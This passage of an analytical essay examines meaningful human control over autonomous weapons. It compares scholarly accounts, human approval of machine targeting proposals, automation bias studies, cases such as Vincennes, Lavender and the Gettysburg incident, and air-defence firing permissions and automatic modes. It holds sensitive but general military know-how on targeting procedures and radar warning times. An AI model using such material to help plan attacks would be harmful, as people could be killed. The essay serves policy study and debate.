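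The same person has to meet both tests. Suppose that the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do. Nobody then meets both tests, although everyone has acted in good faith. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) treats avoiding such gaps as the purpose of the concept.

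The F-16 mission should meet the tracing condition fairly easily. The commander who approved the target presumably understands how a satellite-guided bomb works and expects to answer for the strike, so the pilot's knowledge matters less. The tracking condition is harder to meet. If a family takes shelter in the compound while the aircraft is on its way, the pilot cannot see them. The system can still respond if someone else is watching the compound and can radio the pilot. Otherwise the bomb will fall, even though everyone involved would have accepted the family's presence as a reason to hold back.

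The drone could still be under meaningful human control even though it cannot recognise a family, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow designers to change the surroundings instead of the machine. A driverless car that cannot cope with cyclists could be under control if it had its own lane. Similarly, the drone might be under control over a closed stretch of desert, where it would hardly ever meet a situation it could not handle. It would not be under control on the edge of a town, since civilians could easily arrive within half an hour.

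Tracing also sets a demanding standard for the officer who sends the drone. Mark Roorda argues that a commander who properly follows NATO's targeting procedure keeps an autonomous weapon under control even if no human takes part in the attack stage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can work at a distance, but they doubt that the procedure is enough, because a commander could follow it and still misunderstand the weapon or feel little responsibility for what it does.

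Neither condition makes an attack right. They point out that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has meaningful human control over the weapon, and is guilty because of that control.

### Five levels of control

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, think it is a mistake to look for one standard that fits every weapon. They want human control to do three jobs: stop malfunctions from harming civilians, ensure that someone is accountable, and leave decisions about life and property to a moral agent. How closely a human has to be involved to do these jobs depends on the mission. They distinguish five levels, which they adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

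1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects the target and a human must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and engages targets while a human supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects targets and attacks on the basis of goals that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

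By default, every weapon would have to operate at level 1 or 2. States could agree on exceptions as "if-then" rules. The "if" part would describe the mission, where it takes place and how the weapon works, and the "then" part would give the level of human control required.

For example, level 3 might be acceptable for planned attacks on known targets, or on the high seas where there are no civilians. Level 4 might be acceptable for purely defensive weapons such as Phalanx, whose crews could not approve every shot without endangering the ship. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not make either level the default, partly because people who only approve or supervise tend to trust the machine too much. A weapon that loiters, learns or operates in a swarm is less predictable, which favours level 1 or 2. Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out level 5 unless the limits on space and time are so strict that the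 targeting decisions are "entirely and reliably traceable to human operators".

The F-16 mission is at level 1, since people selected the compound and a person started the attack. At level 3, Amoroso and Tamburrini expect the operator to confirm that nothing has changed that might make a planned attack unlawful. It is slightly odd that the F-16 mission ranks two levels higher, since its pilot cannot confirm this through the cloud. The levels depend on whether a human or a program does each job, not on how well the human does it. Amoroso and Tamburrini address human performance separately, through requirements for training and for machines that can explain their suggestions.

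The drone is at level 5, so the question is whether limits of two kilometres and thirty minutes are strict enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini give no figures, but their discussion of the Brimstone, a British missile, suggests that they are not. In one mode, the Brimstone searches for targets inside a "kill box" marked out by its operator. It cannot loiter, so the operator needs good grounds to believe that there are targets in the box, or the missile will be wasted. Even so, they conclude, with some hesitation, that the missile takes the targeting decision. The case for the drone is weaker, because it can wait half an hour for a radar nobody knew about. If the crew had already located the only radar in the area, the exception might well apply, because people would then have chosen the target.

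An earlier version of the Brimstone missile worked only in autonomous mode, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force therefore issued an urgent requirement for a modified version that a person could guide to a target by laser.

### Where the verdicts differ

| Account | F-16 pilot | Drone limited to a small area for thirty minutes |
|---|---|---|
| ICRAC's 2014 standard | Fails | Fails |
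| Roff and Moyes | Passes if the briefing was accurate and still relevant | Doubtful, because nobody can intervene |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes | Probably passes if the crew knows enough to ensure that the attack is lawful |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Passes if somebody can learn of a change and stop the pilot | Passes in a closed area without civilians, if the commander understands the weapon |
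| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Passes, at level 1 | Probably fails |

The accounts disagree about the F-16 mostly because they disagree about whose knowledge counts. ICRAC wants the commander or operator to understand the full situation, while Horowitz and Scharre let people rely on one another's knowledge.

Ekelhof thinks that whether the pilot has meaningful control may be the wrong question, because other people made so many of the decisions before the flight. She calls this "distributed control" and proposes asking how the military organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions. She also warns that new rules based on a misunderstanding of how armed forces choose targets could weaken existing law.

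Ekelhof is right that a rule about the final button press would miss most of the decisions that matter in this mission. But when many people share control, each can more easily assume that somebody else has checked. The planners may expect the pilot to notice a change at the compound, while the pilot expects the planners to report it. Ekelhof does not say how much control the organisation needs in total, and she accepts that "meaningful human control" could still help set that threshold.

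Distributed control works less well when people do not know the target in advance. The Dutch government has supported a similar idea, in which commanders exercise control when they plan the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), accept control at the planning stage for known targets that planners can map, but not for a loitering weapon, because the conditions that justified its launch may change while it is searching.

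But that objection also applies to the F-16. The drone will strike within thirty minutes of launch or not at all, whereas the staff may have last checked the compound hours before the bomb fell. The pilot's information could easily be older than the crew's. The F-16 mission does have the advantage that people chose this particular compound, which cannot move. It is under better control if the important thing is that a human picks the target, but the drone over an empty desert may be under better control if the important thing is that people can foresee who will be harmed.

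### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States prefers to speak of human judgment. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, an internal policy rather than a statute, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a passage that Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, American delegates to the 2018 UN talks explained the choice by saying that no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" should apply to every context. A sailor who switches on Phalanx and a pilot over a city, for example, need to make different judgements at different times.

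"Control" suggests that somebody can steer or stop the weapon, but a person can finish exercising judgement before launch. A commander who decides that the drone is suitable for this desert and this half hour has used judgement, even if nobody can reach the drone afterwards. The American term, "judgement", therefore covers homing missiles and loitering munitions more easily. Some people prefer "control" for the same reason. One of them, Vignard, is quoted by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven as calling judgement "more passive".

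Amoroso and Tamburrini agree with the Americans that the right level of human control varies, but they disagree about who should set it. They want a strict default with exceptions that states negotiate, while the American phrase lets each armed force decide what is appropriate for its own weapons.

Horowitz and Scharre list the safeguards that the directive attaches to the phrase, including safety features in hardware and software, realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and limits on operating time. These help to ensure that a weapon does what its users intend, but they do not specify how much anyone must know about a particular attack, which is the deciding question in the F-16 pilot's case.

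Critics have called both phrases vague. China told the UN talks in 2018 that meaningful human control and human judgment were "rather general" concepts that needed clarifying. Horowitz and Scharre warned that "meaningful human control" could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that merely shifts the argument to what "meaningful" means. The philosophical article *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) still describes the concept as "relatively vague and contested" in law.

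Roff and Moyes reply that diplomats fixate on the word "meaningful", which only signals that states still have to define the kind of control they want. They add that telling armed forces to obey the law would be no clearer, because they could stretch the legal term "attack" to cover ever larger operations. Amoroso and Tamburrini see some benefit in the ambiguity, since it may help states with different positions find common ground. The United States defends letting the level of control vary, arguing that any fixed level would be wrong for some weapons.

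These are good reasons for starting a negotiation with a loose phrase, but less convincing reasons for putting one into a binding rule. The rival accounts share many ingredients. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* combines them into a single framework built on awareness, the choice of a suitable weapon, control over the context, predictability and accountability. But the accounts still differ on how much of each is necessary and who must have it, and an inspector or a court would need to know both.

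"Appropriate" is a weaker standard than "meaningful" in one respect. A person who fires whenever a light bulb comes on does not have meaningful control under any account of it, but a government could defend the arrangement as appropriate by pointing to the judgement of whoever decided when the bulb should light up.

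## When human approval is only nominal

Many targeting systems show a machine's proposal to a person, who can accept or reject it. That person formally makes the decision, but in practice they may exercise little more judgement than someone who fires whenever a light bulb comes on, even if their screen shows a map, a photograph and a confidence score.

One way to tell whether approval is only nominal is to consider what the person would have done if the machine had been wrong. Their approval is a decision if they would probably have noticed and refused, but it is nominal if they would have approved anyway because they lacked the time, information or freedom to refuse. We learn little from how they handle the machine's correct proposals, since a careful officer and a careless one would both approve them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition is much the same test applied to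 a whole system.

### How much an approver can add

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an area contains 1,000 vehicles, ten of which are rocket launchers that an armed force wants to destroy. A machine flags 95% of the launchers and 2% of the other vehicles. On average, it flags 9.5 launchers and 19.8 of the 990 other vehicles, so only about 32% of the vehicles it flags are targets, even though its error rates seem low.

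The example now includes a person who must approve each attack. A careful approver rejects 80% of the false flags and passes 95% of the true ones, while a compliant approver rejects only 10% of the false flags and passes all the true ones.

| | No approver | Compliant approver | Careful approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers attacked | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Other vehicles attacked | 19.8 | 17.8 | 4.0 |
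| Share of attacks on real targets | 32.4% | 34.8% | 69.5% |

Both the compliant approver and the careful one would satisfy a rule that a human must approve every attack. The compliant one spares about two of the 20 wrongly flagged vehicles, while the careful one spares about 16 and loses half a launcher.

The number of refusals does not show whether someone is exercising judgement. An approver who tossed a coin would reject half the flags, true and false alike, so still only 32% of the attacks would hit real targets. A careful approver working with a nearly perfect machine would approve almost everything. To tell whether approval is nominal, we need to know how often the person rejects false flags in particular, and in a war people may never find out which flags were false.

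### Three causes of nominal approval

The most obvious cause of nominal approval is too little time. The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes an imaginary commander who has 90 seconds to approve a strike. An ally's software has proposed the target with a confidence of 0.94. The ally's intelligence staff, whom the commander has never met, have spent 16 hours building a picture of the target's movements. The commander's legal adviser has 30 seconds to give an opinion.

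Ninety seconds might be enough to check live video of a launcher raising its rockets, but it is not enough to check 16 hours of surveillance. The time an approver needs also grows with the number of proposals. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* gives the example of a fighter pilot supervising a drone that quickly produces a list of targets. If one of them is a mislabelled civilian aircraft, the pilot could easily miss the error in the rush.

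More time would not help an approver who has no independent information. The commander could study the figure of 0.94 for hours without learning whether it was right. The careful approver in the example above can reject 80% of the false flags only if something shows that they are false, such as a second sensor or a soldier who can see the vehicle. A person who looks at the same blurred image as the software may well make the same mistake.

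An approver may also have no real freedom to refuse. Israel's Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures as targets. SIGNAL Media quotes Mimran, a legal expert who has taken part in deliberations about such targets, as saying that commanders may disregard its recommendations. But this formal right does not rule out consequences for an officer who uses it five times in one night. Senior officers could also set standing procedures that direct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) points out that the fault would then lie with those senior officers rather than with the operator.

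Fear of blame can also push people to approve a machine's recommendations. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a worry that soldiers will take less care if they can blame the technology when things go wrong. An officer can use that excuse after approving a bad recommendation, but not after refusing a good one.

### Automation bias

People may approve too readily even when they have enough time, information and freedom. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. It can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss something because the system gave no alert (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the machine is more reliable.

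Training might reduce automation bias, which is a habit of the approver, but it cannot extend a short deadline or supply information missing from the screen. Better machines may not reduce the bias. Kahn and her co-authors cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors from automation bias when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's. After five practice attempts with feedback, they classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers they received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice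 was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

People changed their answers 23% of the time after receiving advice. How readily they followed the AI depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with a little more and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. People who were better at the task also followed the AI less often. Those who had got every practice aircraft right changed their answer after 18% of the AI's recommendations, compared with more than 25% for those who had got them all wrong.

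These rates do not measure automation bias directly, because changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right. Kahn and her co-authors came closer to measuring it in May 2025, when they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it in about 8% of trials and the civilians in about 18%, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

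The cadets also switched almost twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested, which suggests they were paying attention to its reliability. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, so training may explain the result, but the experiment cannot prove it. The civilians had taken part three years earlier, and the cadets were volunteers who had not yet served as officers.

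Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier trials, which would make aversion far more common than bias. That figure is probably too high. It is a share of all trials with AI advice, and only about half of those should have had correct advice, so people would have had to reject about nine in ten correct recommendations. The count seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice and who had nothing to change.

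People deferred much more in a simulated drone mission. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues ran it with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online for *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking them as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot that had earlier told them it could make mistakes gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

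The robot's advice was random. When it disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58% of cases in the laboratory and 67% online. In the laboratory, their accuracy fell from 72% before hearing the advice to 54% after the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65% to 41%.

This was more reasonable than it sounds, because the participants were unsure what they had seen, could not look again and never found out whether they or the robot had been right. The result therefore reflects a lack of independent information as much as automation bias. Holbrook and his co-authors also acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures. Their figures count only cases in which the robot disagreed with the participant, so they are not directly comparable with the 8% and 18% from the aircraft task. Those cover all wrong advice, including advice that matched a participant's initial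 wrong answer.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, found the opposite tendency when it tested 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real system that supports targeting decisions. According to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike might cause a lot of collateral damage. One reader of that blog wondered whether they had behaved differently because they knew they were under scrutiny. That seems possible, and an experiment also cannot easily reproduce the fatigue and repetition of reviewing dozens of targets in a night shift.

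People also defer to human advisers. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human assistant. They then asked the cadets how they would divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their answer. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed it again when the assistant recommended protecting civilians. The question had no correct answer, so the experiment measured influence rather than error. But it suggests that an approver would not be much more independent if the proposals came from a human analyst instead of a machine.

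The results vary too much to give a general rate at which people approve a machine's recommendations without scrutiny. People seem to defer most when they are unsure and cannot check, and less when they have relevant training and can see the evidence. Experiments like these cannot show how officers behave when they believe that refusing a target might get their own soldiers killed.

### Vincennes, Lavender and Iran

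In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and her co-authors, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode this with their own mistaken judgement. How clearly Aegis indicated this is debatable. Other accounts say it showed data that fitted an airliner, such as a steady climb, and the crew misread it.

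On either account, the crew's approval was more than nominal, because they acted on a mistaken conclusion that the machine's data did not support. The machine can also be wrong. In 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft partly because of faulty automated identification.

The best-known allegation of nominal approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that helps to identify suspected combatants. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the army relied heavily on Lavender's output in Gaza. According to his report, Lavender marked 37,000 people, about 10% of its identifications were wrong, and officers approved some targets after as little as 20 seconds.

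The Israeli army denied much of this. According to The Cove, the army acknowledged that Lavender existed but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources that helps human analysts rather than replacing them. It called the figures "baseless in fact". An article in the legal journal JUSTICE adds that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force in the Israeli army. But that principle does not determine how much commanders check before they decide.

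Kahn and her co-authors, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the claim that officers had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence in an identification Israeli commanders required under their rules of engagement. If so, the main human decision may have been where to set the threshold. Approval of each individual could still have been nominal if officers passed every name above that threshold, however long they took. Records of which recommendations officers rejected, and why, would do more to settle the dispute than the exact time they spent on each one.

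Much less is known about the approval step in the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran. AI systems reportedly played a central role in both countries' operations (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, extensively. According to Kahn and her co-authors, the system brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days and helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time.

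Those figures show that the process was fast, but not that the approvals were nominal. Before the war, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. The software might have saved them routine work, such as searching for images and passing messages, and left more time for judgement. It might also have given them far more proposals than they could examine.

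The Pentagon says that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, NDTV reported. This would be true whether commanders checked each target carefully or simply approved what the system proposed. The statement leaves out how long they spent on each target, what they saw apart from Maven's output and how often anyone refused.

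The Pentagon is investigating a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children. The school was next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Blaming either AI or the person who approved the strike would be premature until investigators establish how the school became a target.

### People make mistakes without machines

Some people would reply that human approval is a poor safeguard even when it is real. Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, gives an example in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). In August 2009, he was leading a platoon in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

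Ramos could have refused, and he had several sources of information, but they all pointed to the same wrong answer. He thinks an AI system that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But he opposes letting machines make the decision in close ground combat, where soldiers have to infer what people intend from their behaviour and surroundings.

The Modern War Institute at West Point has published a more direct challenge, which argues that late human overrides are the least reliable way to correct an algorithm's errors in combat. People have little time and incomplete information by then, and often cannot undo their decisions. This is a good argument against relying on someone to catch mistakes in the last few seconds. It is less persuasive against human review in general, because an officer reviewing earlier might have an hour and a second source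 of information.

An approver helps only if the machine performs better with one than it does alone. The careful approver in the worked example is useful despite rejecting some real launchers. But if the machine improved until it flagged only one in 10,000 of the other vehicles, an approver with the same habits would reject about six real launchers for every false flag they caught.

That might still be worthwhile if the machine had wrongly flagged a school bus and the launcher could be attacked the next day. It probably would not be for a ship under missile attack, where rejecting a true warning could kill the crew. Unaided people make mistakes, which is a good reason to give them a machine's advice but does not justify pretending that they are deciding when they are not.

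### What would make refusal real

Several proposals would make people think before the machine's answer can influence them. Holbrook and his co-authors suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the AI gives its recommendation, or showing the recommendation only if the person asks for it. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust among people planning healthy meals. The measures still need testing with soldiers and would be unsuitable where people have only seconds to react.

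Armed forces would need to collect independent information for approvers before the proposal arrives. The Cove suggests that a legal adviser ask whether the target is recognisably lawful on evidence that does not come from the AI. It also proposes a warning label for recommendations that come from a recently updated model or from data of unknown origin, and a second person to authorise the riskiest strikes. The second person would be most useful with access to different evidence, because two approvers who see the same evidence could make the same mistake.

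The evidence on explanations is mixed. In *Black Box Warfare*, features that explained the AI's recommendations made participants less averse to them and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But Kahn and her co-authors warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation probably helps most when it points to something the approver can check, such as the photograph that the software classified as showing a launcher.

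An officer's freedom to refuse depends on orders and career pressures as well as on software. The system should not treat a missed deadline as approval, at least when nobody is under immediate attack. Officers should not have to justify a refusal more thoroughly than an approval. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", but an officer who simply goes along with the AI's recommendations would satisfy that wording.

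Armed forces could also measure whether approval is nominal by mixing known false targets into the machine's proposals during exercises and recording how many each approver rejects. Approvers would work under realistic deadlines and with the screens they use in operations. Airports already test security staff similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. The false targets would have to resemble the machine's real mistakes, since an officer who rejects a bus might still approve a lorry with a long tube on its back.

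## Readiness states and firing permission in conventional forces

A person can refuse a shot only if the weapon needs human approval to fire. Whether it does depends on the orders in force, what the crew has switched on and the weapon's operating mode. These arrangements are easiest to see in air defence, where crews must be able to fire within seconds while friendly aircraft pass overhead all day.

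### Hold, tight and free

Air defenders work under a weapons control status, an order that sets out when they may fire. Army Study Guide, a website that reproduces US Army training tasks, gives three levels:

- Weapons hold: crews may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.
- Weapons tight: crews may fire only at aircraft that they have positively identified as hostile.
- Weapons free: crews may fire at any aircraft that they have not positively identified as friendly.

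Weapons tight and weapons free differ in how crews may treat unidentified aircraft. Suppose an airliner's transponder has failed and does not reply to a radar station's identification signal. A crew at weapons tight must not fire on the airliner, because it has not been identified as hostile. At weapons free, the crew may shoot it down unless it has been identified as friendly.

The weapons control status is separate from the air defence warning, which is red when an attack is imminent or under way, yellow when one is probable and white when one is improbable. A red warning does not give anyone permission to fire. A crew could be under both a red warning and weapons hold, for instance while friendly bombers are returning through the same airspace.

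In American forces, the area air defence commander or a qualified regional or sector commander sets the status for a whole theatre. A battery commander may therefore have no power to loosen the battery's status, although US Air Force doctrine lets the higher commanders delegate the power to set it down to the tactical level. US Army doctrine leaves command of air-defence units with Army commanders, but the joint force commander's directives govern their fire.

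Even at weapons hold, the strictest status, a crew may fire if it believes it is under attack, so much depends on how the crew or its computer recognises an attack. The status is also only an order and does not change the weapon itself, so a crew that misunderstands it can still fire.

### What physically stops a weapon from firing

A readiness state describes how many steps separate a weapon from firing. American soldiers use colours to name the states of their rifles. At green the rifle has no magazine and an empty chamber, at amber it has a magazine but an empty chamber, and at red it has a round in the chamber and the safety catch on. A commander orders a change of state, but a soldier has to make it by hand, so an order alone cannot make a rifle at green fire.

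Before a missile battery can fire, the radar must be running, the missiles loaded, the consoles staffed and the launchers switched from standby to ready. A launcher on standby will not fire, even if the computer in the control station has found a target and calculated how to hit it.

Safe and arm switches are usually the last physical barrier to firing. A fighter pilot has to turn on a master arm switch before the release button will work. American warships with the Aegis combat system have a fire inhibit switch. Until a sailor turns it with a key, the firing circuit is disconnected and no console on the ship can launch a missile.

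"Safe" also has a second meaning. Many munitions have a safe-and-arm device in the fuze, which keeps the warhead from exploding until the munition has travelled some distance. The device protects the people who fire the weapon but does not prevent a launch. Someone who says a missile "isn't armed" may therefore mean that it cannot leave the launcher, or only that it cannot explode yet.

| Measure | What it controls | Who may change it | Physical or an order |
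|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons control status | Which aircraft crews may fire at | The area air defence commander, or officers with delegated power | An order |
| Readiness state | How many steps remain before firing | A commander orders it and the crew carries it out | An order with a physical result |
| Safe and arm switch | Whether the firing circuit is complete | The crew, on orders or under standing procedures | Physical |
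| Operating mode | Whether the weapon waits for approval | The crew, within its commander's orders | A setting in the machine |
| Hold fire or cease fire | Whether an engagement continues | Whoever controls the engagement | An order, which crews may carry out with a switch |

In a stand-down, people deliberately return weapons to a state where they cannot fire until somebody acts. They can unload a gun, lock away its ammunition or just switch it to safe. Unloading protects better against mistakes than a switch does but takes longer to reverse, a trade-off nuclear forces also face. Units that expect a missile attack at any moment therefore tend to choose a shallow stand-down, in which one switch is off and everything else stays on.

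### Stopping an engagement

American air defenders have traditionally distinguished two orders to stop firing. After "cease fire", crews launch nothing more at the target but let missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order that also requires crews to stop missiles in flight if they can. It is different from "weapons hold", which limits the engagements crews may begin.

Some weapons let operators carry out the emergency order. Operators of Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, can abort a missile in flight, according to John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has studied the operation of air-defence systems for more than 35 years.

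An order to stop firing works only if somebody hears it. On 22 December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18 jets that were returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew mistook the first jet for an anti-ship missile from Yemen's Houthi movement. One missile destroyed that jet after its two aviators ejected. Another passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet.

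The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that Navy investigators found people on the cruiser had ignored or not heard calls to cease fire. The equipment that should have recognised the jets as friendly was not working, and the sailors on watch did not know this. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. The investigators still held the commanding officer responsible, because they judged his decision to shoot wrong given the information he had.

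### From manual to automatic

Patriot, Phalanx and Aegis all have modes in which a person must approve each shot, and modes in which the machine fires unless a person stops it.

| System | A person approves each shot | The machine fires on what matches | How people can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode | Halt the engagement or abort the missile |
| Phalanx | Manual mode | Automatic mode | Hold fire from the control panel |
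| Aegis | Manual and semi-automatic modes | Automatic mode, with criteria set beforehand | Cancel the engagement or turn the fire inhibit switch |

Phalanx does the same work in manual and automatic mode up to the moment of firing. In automatic mode it then fires by itself, while in manual mode it displays a recommendation to fire and waits for the operator to press a button. In a manual shot, the operator may therefore do no more than press that button, a second or two after the machine has finished everything else.

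Aegis links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. Sources use different names for its modes but describe the same range of automation. In manual operation, the crew selects a radar track and orders the engagement. In semi-automatic operation, the computer prepares the shot and a person orders the launch. In the most automatic mode, the ship launches at any track that meets criteria its commander has approved, unless someone intervenes.

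The modes with more human involvement are not always safer. People fired the missiles that destroyed Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, but they relied on Aegis for information about the aircraft. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes an Aegis display that showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was climbing or descending. Operators had to work that out by comparing readings in their heads, on paper or with a calculator. An engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had argued for a better display in the mid-1970s.

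Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number without alerting the crew. In one reconstruction, the crew then asked about the old number and received data on an American aircraft coming in to land on a carrier. That could explain why several people reported that the airliner was descending when it was actually climbing.

Patriot's history shows how an automatic mode can spread beyond its original purpose. According to Hawley, a contractor's engineer told him that Patriot's automatic firing logic came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles in the 1970s. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because the system would fire only in a nuclear war and at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly. The Army fielded Patriot in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use automatic mode.

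That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi ballistic missiles that were too fast for step-by-step approval. The Army left the war confident in the mode and kept using it. Hawley had warned against relying on it, and described the dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper. His main complaint was that automatic mode was nearly all or nothing, giving operators few chances to influence an engagement once it had begun.

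How much people leave to a weapon system does not depend on its hardware alone. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis to show that organisations can use similar technology in very different ways.

### Automatic mode as standing permission

A crew that switches a weapon to automatic mode permits it to fire at targets that have not yet appeared. People set the limits of this standing permission in advance: what criteria a target must meet, where the weapon may fire and how long the mode stays on.

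In a simplified example, a captain approves automatic fire at anything that flies below 30 metres, moves faster than 250 metres a second, approaches from the east and does not identify itself as friendly. An airliner at 10,000 metres would not meet these criteria, but a friendly jet with a broken transponder might if it came in low and fast from the east. The captain can judge that risk beforehand by finding out who else will be flying there, but the judgement is useful only while that information remains correct.

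In February 1991 the battleship Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar, during an Iraqi missile attack. The Phalanx gun on a nearby American frigate, the Jarrett, was in automatic mode. It fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the Missouri. The Jarrett's crew had given permission to fire at incoming threats, and the gun's automatic system misidentified the chaff as one.

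Weapons free is also a standing permission, but it is given to people. A gunner at weapons free may fire at an unidentified aircraft but may also decide to wait, perhaps because the aircraft is flying slowly along an airline route. A gun in automatic mode fires at everything that meets the criteria unless someone stops it, so giving a machine this kind of permission is closer to committing to fire.

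The duration of a firing permission needs as much care as its criteria. On a ship, the permission usually lasts until someone changes the mode, so a tired watch crew could leave it in force long after the threat has gone.

### Why automatic modes exist

A ship's radar cannot see a low-flying missile until the missile comes over the horizon. For a height of *h* metres, the distance to the horizon is √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the radius of the Earth. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, which engineers allow for by using four-thirds of the true radius. That gives 4.12√*h* kilometres. The radar and the missile each have a height, so the greatest distance at which one can see the other is about

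4.12(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) kilometres.

A radar 16 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying 5 metres above the water from about 26 kilometres away (4.12 × (√16 + √5)). A missile moving at 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 86 seconds. At 850 metres a second, it takes 30 seconds.

| Height of the radar | Distance at which it can see the missile | Warning at 300 m/s | Warning at 850 m/s |
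|---|---|---|---|
| 16 metres | 26 km | 86 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 32 metres | 33 km | 108 seconds | 38 seconds |
| 7,500 metres, on an aircraft | 366 km | 20 minutes | 7 minutes |

The crew has only part of that time to decide. Suppose they want to destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship, with an interceptor that averages 900 metres a second and so takes nearly six seconds to cover that distance. They must then launch within 63 seconds of first detecting the slower missile, or within 19 seconds of detecting the faster one. Confirming the radar track takes up some of that time.

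A practised crew could probably approve one shot in 63 seconds. If eight missiles arrive together, it has less than eight seconds for each. A gun such as Phalanx has even less time because it works at very short range. If it can hit a missile only in the last 1.5 kilometres, it has five seconds against the slower missile and less than two against the faster one. Nobody can examine a target and approve the shot in that time, so the crew's only realistic options are to approve firing in advance or not to fire.

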